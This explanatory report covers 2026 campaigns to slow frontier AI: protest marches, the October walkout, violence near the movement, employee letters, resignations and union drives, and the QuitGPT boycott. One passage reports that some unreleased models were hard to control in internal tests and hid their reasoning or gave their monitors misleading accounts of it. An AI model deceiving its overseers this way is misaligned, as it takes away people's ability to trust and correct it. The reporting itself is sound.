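Trazzi went on to organise Stop the AI Race, which extended the hunger strikers' demand from one company to every major lab. The group wants each lab's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". Sloan joined the July march because this demand was clear and a company could conceivably meet it, but would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general.

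Nobody has said which labs are "major", how long the proposed pause would last or what would make it "credible". The list of labs matters a lot because any one of them can block the pause. If each lab independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, three labs would all agree about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), but six would do so only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 26%). A shorter list makes agreement more likely but leaves out firms that could then overtake the labs that paused.

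Even if every chief executive signed, the pause might never begin. Each would have promised to stop once the others had stopped, so they could all keep training larger models without breaking their word. They would also need to agree on a date to stop and a way to check that everyone had. Trazzi seems to recognise that signatures are only a start. At the first march, in March 2026, he said he thought it would be possible to enforce a pause "once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause" (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*).

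A promise to pause only if every rival does reveals little about the firm that makes it, because a chief executive who never intends to pause can sign safely if at least one rival, perhaps in China, is sure to refuse. The promises could still be useful. At present each firm can blame the others for the race. If all but one signed, everyone could see which firm was preventing a pause, and politicians would know whom to press. The signatories would also find it harder to oppose a law that imposed the same pause on everyone.

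Trazzi has objected to firms that say only what they "expect" to do, and by the July march no chief executive had made the promise in the form Stop the AI Race wanted. Executives could discuss the demand for months without embarrassment and without agreeing to anything.

### From executives to the public

Stop the AI Race's marches in San Francisco did not grow steadily. The table puts them alongside the London march and the October walkout.

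| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London, OpenAI to Google and Meta | More than 300, according to PauseAI |
| 21 March | San Francisco, Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI | "Dozens" at the start, according to Campbell |
| 11 July | San Francisco, OpenAI to Anthropic | "Low hundreds", according to Sloan |
| 17 September | San Francisco, OpenAI to Anthropic and City Hall | "A few dozen", according to the New York Post |
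| 20 October | San Francisco, outside OpenAI | About two dozen, according to KQED |

These figures are rough, and the people who reported them counted in different ways. PauseAI had an interest in a high number for London. The March figure covers only the people who gathered at the first stop, so it may miss some who joined later. "Low hundreds" could mean 200 or 400. Even so, no plausible correction would make the figures show steady growth.

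Turnout fell in September even though public alarm about AI was much higher than in July. Several employees of the leading firms had just spoken out or resigned, and Amodei had called for slower progress five days before the march. The drop may reflect how the marches were organised more than how many people were worried. A coalition of 13 groups backed the July march, which took place on a Saturday afternoon. In September, Trazzi's group gave people a few days' notice of a march at 9 a.m. on a Thursday.

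The organisers also changed their target for the September march. In March and July they had asked chief executives for a promise, but now they asked San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an "AI emergency" and enforce a pause within the city. Trazzi had moved from trying to persuade executives towards getting the public's attention, and local people could press this demand on politicians they had elected. A city pause seems unlikely to stop the race. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but they can train models in data centres elsewhere, and a city order could not restrict Google's or Meta's work outside the city. In the two-firm example, the order would penalise only some of the competitors, and they might avoid it by moving.

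Appealing to the public also changes how Trazzi should judge success. A small crowd can be enough to sway five or six executives if it embarrasses them or offers them an easy way to agree, but a campaign aimed at politicians needs voters, as PauseAI has argued all along. By that measure, a few dozen people outside Anthropic's headquarters is a poor turnout, especially in a week when the Dreamforce technology conference next door drew more than 40,000.

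### The October walkout

The widest protest of 2026 came mostly from people new to the subject. In August, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched the Irreplaceable campaign, which called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its 18 listed partners included National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen. Stop the AI Race also joined, but most of the other partners had built their memberships around issues other than AI.

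KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, with about two dozen people at the one outside OpenAI. If that was typical, around 1,200 people took part nationwide, although rallies in places such as New York may have been much larger. The list of partners is therefore a weak guide to turnout, since a union's leaders can endorse a walkout but each member decides whether to join it.

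Irreplaceable wanted a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set limits on the technology. PauseAI's proposed pause would last until people knew how to build powerful AI safely. Irreplaceable's pause could end sooner, since Congress might pass a law that satisfied the unions on jobs but did nothing about the risk of losing control of AI. But its end point is clearer, because everyone can see when a law has passed, while researchers may never agree that a system is safe.

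The broader message could attract many more people. Protesters outside OpenAI held signs about water for data centres and the power of technology companies, and Irreplaceable lists lost jobs, surveillance and climate damage alongside the danger of extinction. Da Rui and Fournes want a movement that focuses on catastrophic risk, and they warn that one built on general anger at AI could drift away from that focus. PauseAI was not among the walkout's listed partners, but its own earlier London march would have been half the size without the people who came mainly because of present-day harms.

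Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. Even if attendance doubled every seven months from the 300 people in London, a protest would not reach a million until late 2032. An AI disaster could speed up that growth, and PauseAI is partly counting on one, but that would mean waiting for the kind of harm the pause is supposed to prevent.

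### Splits, violence and the charge of fakery

Da Rui and Fournes say that a movement needs several kinds of people: ordinary citizens, organisers, insiders who draft policy, and rebels who force the issue into public view. They see PauseAI as an organiser and use its protests to look mainstream. They think the group would lose its credibility with politicians if it broke the law, but they credit radicals with widening the range of ideas people take seriously. Through this "radical flank effect", PauseAI may gain from blockades it would never join, and it may also be blamed when they go wrong.

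In November 2025, Stop AI expelled Kirchner after he allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of its leaders, during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Members feared that he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees, so they warned the police and OpenAI, which locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people there. He missed a court hearing the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. No attack followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in July 2026.

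Stop AI later said it had also removed Reichstadter in 2025, but Gazetteer SF reported that he spoke for its cause outside Kaufmyn's trial and described him as affiliated with the group. The organisation is so small and loosely organised that it is hard for outsiders to know who speaks for it, and for its leaders to know who will follow its rules.

Prosecutors say that on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting an outside gate alight. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He faces charges including attempted murder and pleaded not guilty in May (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). Altman published a photograph of his husband and their young child, hoping it "might dissuade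 the next person" (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

The campaign groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate (Fortune, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had never held a role in the group but had posted 34 messages on its public Discord forum over two years. None of the messages openly called for violence, though its moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said that he had once asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

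Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that young and anxious followers can turn to violence after hearing that extinction is imminent, even if nobody tells them to. The groups' rules against violence don't answer her objection, which is to what they say about the danger. In defence of the blockades, Kaufmyn asked what other people would do if they believed, as she does, that there is a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. She chose to sit in front of a door, but someone else with that belief might turn to violence.

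But the fact that one suspect read a forum doesn't show that it drove him to attack anyone, and Moreno-Gama could have found the same warnings in Altman's own statements. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating people who want regulation as extremists. He thinks ignoring their concerns could deepen the resentment that leads to violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks nonviolent protest matters more after the attack because it gives frightened people something else to do. She may be right, but her claim is no easier to prove than Weiss-Blatt's.

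Other critics think the movement is fake. After the September march, the conservative site HotAir ran an excerpt from a post by Leslie Eastman, who argued that the protesters' custom T-shirts and careful message suggested something other than a grassroots movement (Welborn 2026, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*). This is weak evidence, because T-shirts are cheap and organised protests usually have a message. PauseAI's dependence on the Future of Life Institute is better evidence, since it means a wealthy nonprofit is paying for part of a movement that looks spontaneous. Even Sloan, who enjoyed the July march, wondered who had paid for the marching band. But the small budget and turnout make the charge less plausible. PauseAI has had about $200,000 a year to spend across more than 15 countries, and most of the San Francisco protests drew a few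 dozen people.

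## Organising by employees inside the AI firms

Employees can put pressure on an AI company in ways that outside protesters cannot, as Google's staff showed in 2018. Google was supplying image-recognition software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 eventually signed, roughly one in twenty employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and about a dozen people resigned.

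On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff at a meeting that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. According to Gizmodo, she gave the backlash as a reason, saying it had been terrible for the company. A week after the meeting, Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. Google had then done most of what its employees had publicly asked for, and the evidence that their pressure influenced the company is better than the evidence for any protest outside an AI firm's offices.

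Giving way cost Google little, though. Greene had put the contract's value at $9 million, which Alphabet earned in under an hour, although executives had hoped it would lead to much larger ones. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, cited the global competition for leadership in AI.

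Military work still troubles AI staff. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against loosening limits on such work (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Organising a campaign is harder than signing a letter. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a researcher's months of asking senior and respected people to defend the company's old commitment against killer robots, which nearly all of them declined to do.

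### Why firms listen to their researchers

Few people know how to train a frontier model. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for them pushed the highest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. A researcher who leaves may also join a rival. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best people. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that managers at Google DeepMind worry so much about staff leaving that the company has had no layoffs in years.

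Employees also know what is happening inside the company. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for the evaluation group METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. Until outside evaluators have regular access, the public largely depends on employees for this information. Employees' complaints can also affect recruitment if, as Amodei says, candidates compare the firms' safety practices.

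Financial incentives discourage employees from protesting. AI firms pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, meaning employees receive them only after staying for a set time. Leaving early means giving up a great deal of money, and those who stay have a reason to avoid saying anything that might lower the company's value. Some contracts also include non-disparagement terms, which forbid employees to criticise the company, sometimes even after they have left. One resignation also rarely stops a project, because a large firm can usually hire a replacement or reassign staff.

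Companies may soon be able to replace staff with AI. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. If AI systems take over more of the research, staff will lose bargaining power just when many of them most want to slow development.

### The right to warn

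In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it and threatened to cancel their vested shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the threat and had not known about it. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

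On 4 June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism or using employees' shares to punish it, and to build a culture that tolerated open criticism. They also asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. Six of the 13 withheld their names.

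OpenAI had made its biggest concession 12 days before the letter appeared, so press coverage and Kokotajlo's refusal deserve more credit than the letter. New exit papers also could not solve every problem. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI researchers who tried to publish work on AI's risks faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish.

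A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave the signatories part of what they wanted. It protects some employees of frontier developers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of safety incidents, when they report a serious danger to managers or the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. But it does not create the right to go public that the letter sought.

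Google DeepMind was slower to change its contracts. When the researcher Sofia Liguori resigned over its military work in 2026, she published an employment agreement that barred staff for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. She found no other frontier lab with so strict a clause. Steinhorn wrote in December that DeepMind was looking at amending the contracts retroactively, and credited Liguori's campaign. That response matches the campaign's demand well, but DeepMind had not yet made the change.

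### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They argued that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They said that society might need "the option to buy time", but that the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist. They made no demands of their employers, but asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

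The statement's page listed 1,171 signatories soon after its release, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. They included Anthropic co-founders Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the smaller lab Thinking Machines, was listed first.

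The table shows the number of signatories at each large firm on the first day, based on a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. The companies' responses come from ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which carried a CNN report, and Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Company's response by 29 July |
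|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 (47%) | Endorsed the statement; "glad to see broad agreement" on the need for such tools |
| OpenAI | 330 (29%) | Endorsed the statement; hoped to contribute to work led by the US government |
| Google | 191 (17%) | No immediate reply to CNN |
| Meta | 62 (5%) | Declined to comment |
| Others | 18 (2%) | |

The two companies that endorsed the statement employed about three quarters of the people who signed it. Their staff may have persuaded them to endorse it, but the companies' support could just as easily have encouraged staff to sign, since it is much safer to sign a petition when the chief executive has signed it too. Meta stayed silent even though its chief scientist had signed.

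The request was narrow. The signatories did not specify how capable AI would have to become before pacing should start, set a deadline for the tools, or name an agency to build them. They also made no commitments about their own work, so they remained free to train larger models. Some signatories wanted more. Schulman hoped that labs would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the statement that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

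*Pacing the Frontier* addressed its request to somebody else, so OpenAI and Anthropic gave up nothing by endorsing it, whereas the Maven letter made a demand that managers had to accept or refuse. Altman said that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and told reporters that he had discussed the need with White House officials, according to Axios. With so many executives among the signatories, and OpenAI helping to shape the wording, *Pacing the Frontier* looks at least as much like joint industry lobbying as worker organising.

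Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or 24%, kept their names private. They may have feared online abuse or trouble with a future employer more than their present managers, but many employees at these companies still seem wary of speaking openly on the subject.

The list could also help people organise stronger action later. Schulman signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A researcher who would stop work only if hundreds of colleagues did the same needs to know that they share her worry and that they know she has it. A public list can show this on a larger scale than private conversations can.

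### Resignations in the autumn

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". He was leaving the industry and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

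Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. Fortune (2026) reported that he judged OpenAI's staff to be less aware of what was at stake than Anthropic's, whom he described as well aware but "locked in a race".

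The whistleblower left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). This made him more credible, because critics could not accuse him of protecting an investment. Few of his colleagues could leave while giving up so little, since those who had stayed longer usually had more to lose.

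Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote, "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. This was his personal estimate, and many serious researchers give far lower ones. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Two days after Coxon's post, Gao wrote that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down", a quote Irreplaceable later used to promote its walkout. Anthropic itself had not responded by 9 September.

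Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, and public attention to AI risk surged, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. No march or open letter against AI had reached so many people so quickly. Amodei called for slower progress in an essay four days after the resignation, but he gave different reasons and had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Coxon may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay more than its content.

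David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and wrote in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October that the company's "culture is broken". Robinson called OpenAI's method trial and error. Robinson argued that a company that releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards is certain to fail from time to time, and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. Robinson wanted AI firms to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

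Two days before the essay appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) identifies them as safety researchers and adds that TechCrunch reported no link between the dismissals and Robinson's exit. OpenAI told Curi that the three had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. Colleagues who were thinking of exposing a danger may have taken the dismissals as a warning, even though a company has good reason to protect secrets that could help thieves or rivals.

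### Whether to stay or leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, including those he had trained. He admits that he spent years playing down the dangers because he loved the work, and asks readers whether they are doing the same. He thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes clash with the firms' main aim of releasing the next model. He also rejects each company's argument that it must win because only it would use the technology morally.

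Bengio can also offer researchers jobs. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. This gives him an interest in the outcome, but it also makes his request more practical, since researchers who left would have somewhere to work.

Bengio grants that people who stay have access to far more information and resources than outsiders. Benton describes a stronger objection, that when careful people leave, "less conscientious people take their place". Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers worry a lot about safety, and 30 of them resign. If one in ten of their replacements shares the worry, the number of worried researchers falls to 13. The company then has fewer people who would object to a dangerous training run, report one or refuse to work on it.

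This objection depends on the company finding good replacements. If it can't, 30 resignations will slow it down, which is what many of those leaving want. Otherwise they won't, and staying is worthwhile only if the worried researchers can change what the company does. The job also matters. A pretraining researcher who leaves reduces the company's ability to build larger models, while a safety researcher who leaves may reduce only its ability to control them. Coxon's exit is therefore easier to justify on these grounds than a safety researcher's would be.

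People who stayed at OpenAI told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Of the three, the cancelled donation is the best evidence of employee influence, because it followed the researchers' public criticism and was consistent with it.

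An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying the company's policy positions are driven by "what we're seeing in our own technology". Executives were also adapting to a political backlash, and companies that expected regulation anyway had a reason to help write it. Even if the researchers deserve most of the credit, they won support for disclosure and auditing rules and a smaller political budget, neither of which slowed the training of a model.

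Benton chose a middle course by joining METR, where he can still use what he learned at Anthropic and wants to show that outsiders can check what AI companies are doing. He doubts there will be enough political will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is improving. He thinks even holding progress at its present pace could be a win. He also points out that companies that agreed to hold back together could face antitrust claims, so good intentions among their staff would not be enough.

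### Doubts about the strongest models

By November some employees were questioning whether their companies should release their best models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. The sources said many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

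These accounts are anonymous, and Mills does not say how many employees hold each view, but several of the claims match what Hubinger and other named researchers have said in public. Some staff also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety and had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

One option under debate was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but would not necessarily slow development, because a firm could still use its strongest model for AI research and build the next one sooner, while outsiders knew even less about it. Anthropic made a similar point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI pointed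 to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company told Mills that it had acted because of its employees' objections.

### Unions and strikes

There is no public record of researchers at a frontier AI firm striking or jointly refusing to work in order to slow AI down. Headlines in September about a strike vote at OpenAI and Anthropic concerned 14,000 security guards employed by contractors such as Allied Universal at the California offices of several technology companies. The guards authorised a strike over unfair labour practices (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026).

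Researchers at Google DeepMind in London have come closest to organising formally. On 12 November two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on union recognition. The result would be legally binding on the company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, puts the number of eligible staff at roughly 1,000, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union complained that management had treated earlier talks as a "box-ticking exercise". DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout. As of 1 December, the staff had not voted.

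Google has also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. This is weak evidence of staff pressure, because a new law had just given unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

The DeepMind organisers are mainly concerned about military uses of AI, especially by Israel in Gaza, and want the right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds. Such a right might protect a researcher who refused to help train a dangerous model. But DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which technologies its members work on. If DeepMind is right, winning the ballot would not give researchers a formal say over how fast the company builds AI.

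Conditions for unions are less favourable in the United States. According to figures Steinhorn cites, only 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% in other occupations. One DeepMind organiser thinks American researchers worry more about extinction than about military contracts, and that this concern could be enough for them to start their own union movement. Liguori believes the companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need constant maintenance, but she doesn't think a strike is close.

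## The consumer boycott of ChatGPT

In early February 2026, a group of American democracy activists launched QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to delete ChatGPT and cancel their subscriptions. They were not trying to slow AI down, and in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the nonprofit Psst.org, the organisers said they were "not an anti-AI movement". Their campaign is still a useful test of whether customers can change what a frontier AI company does.

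The QuitGPT boycott began in response to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. The organisers described it as the largest gift in the committee's latest filing. They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop giving money to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs. They also accused the company of making users emotionally dependent on a chatbot. According to the trade site Everything-PR, OpenAI replied that its employees' political activity was personal and that the company itself had not donated to super PACs.

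QuitGPT's first Instagram post got 20 million views, and by mid-February the campaign claimed 700,000 supporters, as Futurism reported. Two weeks later OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon, and the claimed number of supporters rose much faster.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. By February 2026, the Pentagon was insisting that its AI suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to permit two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. It stood to lose a $200 million contract, according to Tom's Hardware.

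Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that existing law did not protect Americans well enough. The government can legally buy records of their movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them.

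The Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic and label it a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had ever received. It also threatened to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Officials said they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions, according to Fortune (2026). They set a deadline of 27 February, and Amodei refused the day before. Trump then ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's services. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified military systems, as Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates 'opportunistic and sloppy' Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported.

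Employees at Google and OpenAI had tried to prevent this. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked their leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for the same two purposes (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). The Pentagon could replace any one firm that refused, so refusing would work only if the other firms also refused.

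The letter had more than 200 signatures on the day of OpenAI's deal, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A day later, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed, according to mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

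The letter did not stop OpenAI from taking Anthropic's place. By April Google was negotiating with the Pentagon too, and hundreds of its AI researchers signed another letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published part of its contract with the Pentagon on 28 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows that the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", close to the terms Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI argued that its technical safeguards distinguished its contract from those terms. The models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would control the safety filters, and its security-cleared staff would be involved.

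The contract restricted the monitoring of Americans' "private information", but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this might not cover data that brokers sell, which was the loophole Amodei had described. Sam Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the deal. On 2 March, three days after making the deal, OpenAI announced new wording.

| | First published terms | Terms announced on 2 March |
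|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Included in the ban |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Not excluded | Would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control by AI where law or policy requires a human | No change |

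Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the surveillance language a significant improvement but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. Other legal experts doubted that anyone could enforce the surveillance ban (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). It covers only "intentional" surveillance, so the Pentagon might argue that it had collected Americans' data by accident. When Axios reported the change, OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed it.

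Altman told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal on the Friday. He said he had been trying to calm the dispute, but that the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On X, he said OpenAI adopted the new wording because protecting civil liberties was critical and "there was so much focus on this" that the company wanted to make the point especially clear.

### Customers, staff or critics

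The new wording is a real concession, and public criticism very probably caused it. The change came within three days and matched one of the critics' main demands, and Altman mentioned the attention the issue was getting. But he did not say whose attention mattered, whereas Google's cloud chief had been clearer about why Google dropped Project Maven.

Employees probably had more influence than customers. Many of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter, and Altman first apologized in a post to them. The research scientist Aidan McLaughlin had written publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy. Staff and outside analysts also asked for independent lawyers to review the full contract.

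Critics with legal knowledge probably influenced the details of OpenAI's contract, since OpenAI could not have learned from cancelled subscriptions that the contract left out data from brokers. Anthropic had sought similar protection in its own talks, and Altman had been answering questions about the deal on X.

Customers may still have made the problem more urgent. People were already deleting the app in unusual numbers on the Saturday, and OpenAI could have seen this in its own data before Altman asked for changes. QuitGPT's organisers count Altman's admission of a mistake among their achievements, but there is no public evidence that he was responding to the boycott.

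The change was also easy for the Pentagon to accept. An official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The critics won no concessions on autonomous weapons.

QuitGPT's original demand was about political money, and the Pentagon contract did not affect it. Brockman later partly met that demand by cancelling a donation to a pro-AI political group, but he did so after criticism from OpenAI's own researchers, so the cancellation is weak evidence that the boycott worked.

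### Pledges and measured behaviour

*'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reports that QuitGPT's total grew from 700,000 in mid-February to 1.5 million on 2 March. It passed 2.5 million that week, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, and later reached 4.5 million. These figures come from the organisers and include people who only shared a boycott message on social media. Even if all 2.5 million had stopped using ChatGPT in early March, they would have been about one in 360 of its more than 900 million weekly users.

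In their interview with Psst.org, the organisers estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 subscription cancellations. By that count, about one in 22 supporters cancelled because of the campaign, although many of the others may never have had a subscription. Psst.org did not verify the estimate, and OpenAI has not published cancellation figures.

The best measurements come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to almost four times the previous day's level. The organisers' figure is "almost 600%". From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls averaged about three times the previous month's level.

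The table shows what happened to the number of people downloading and using each app in the United States that weekend.

| Change from the previous day | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Saturday | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday | −5% | +8% |

ChatGPT's American daily users were only 2% below their level the previous week, so the usual weekend dip probably accounts for much of the fall. Downloads had jumped by 14% on the Friday, and after falling by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday they were about 6% below Thursday's level (1.14 × 0.87 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94).

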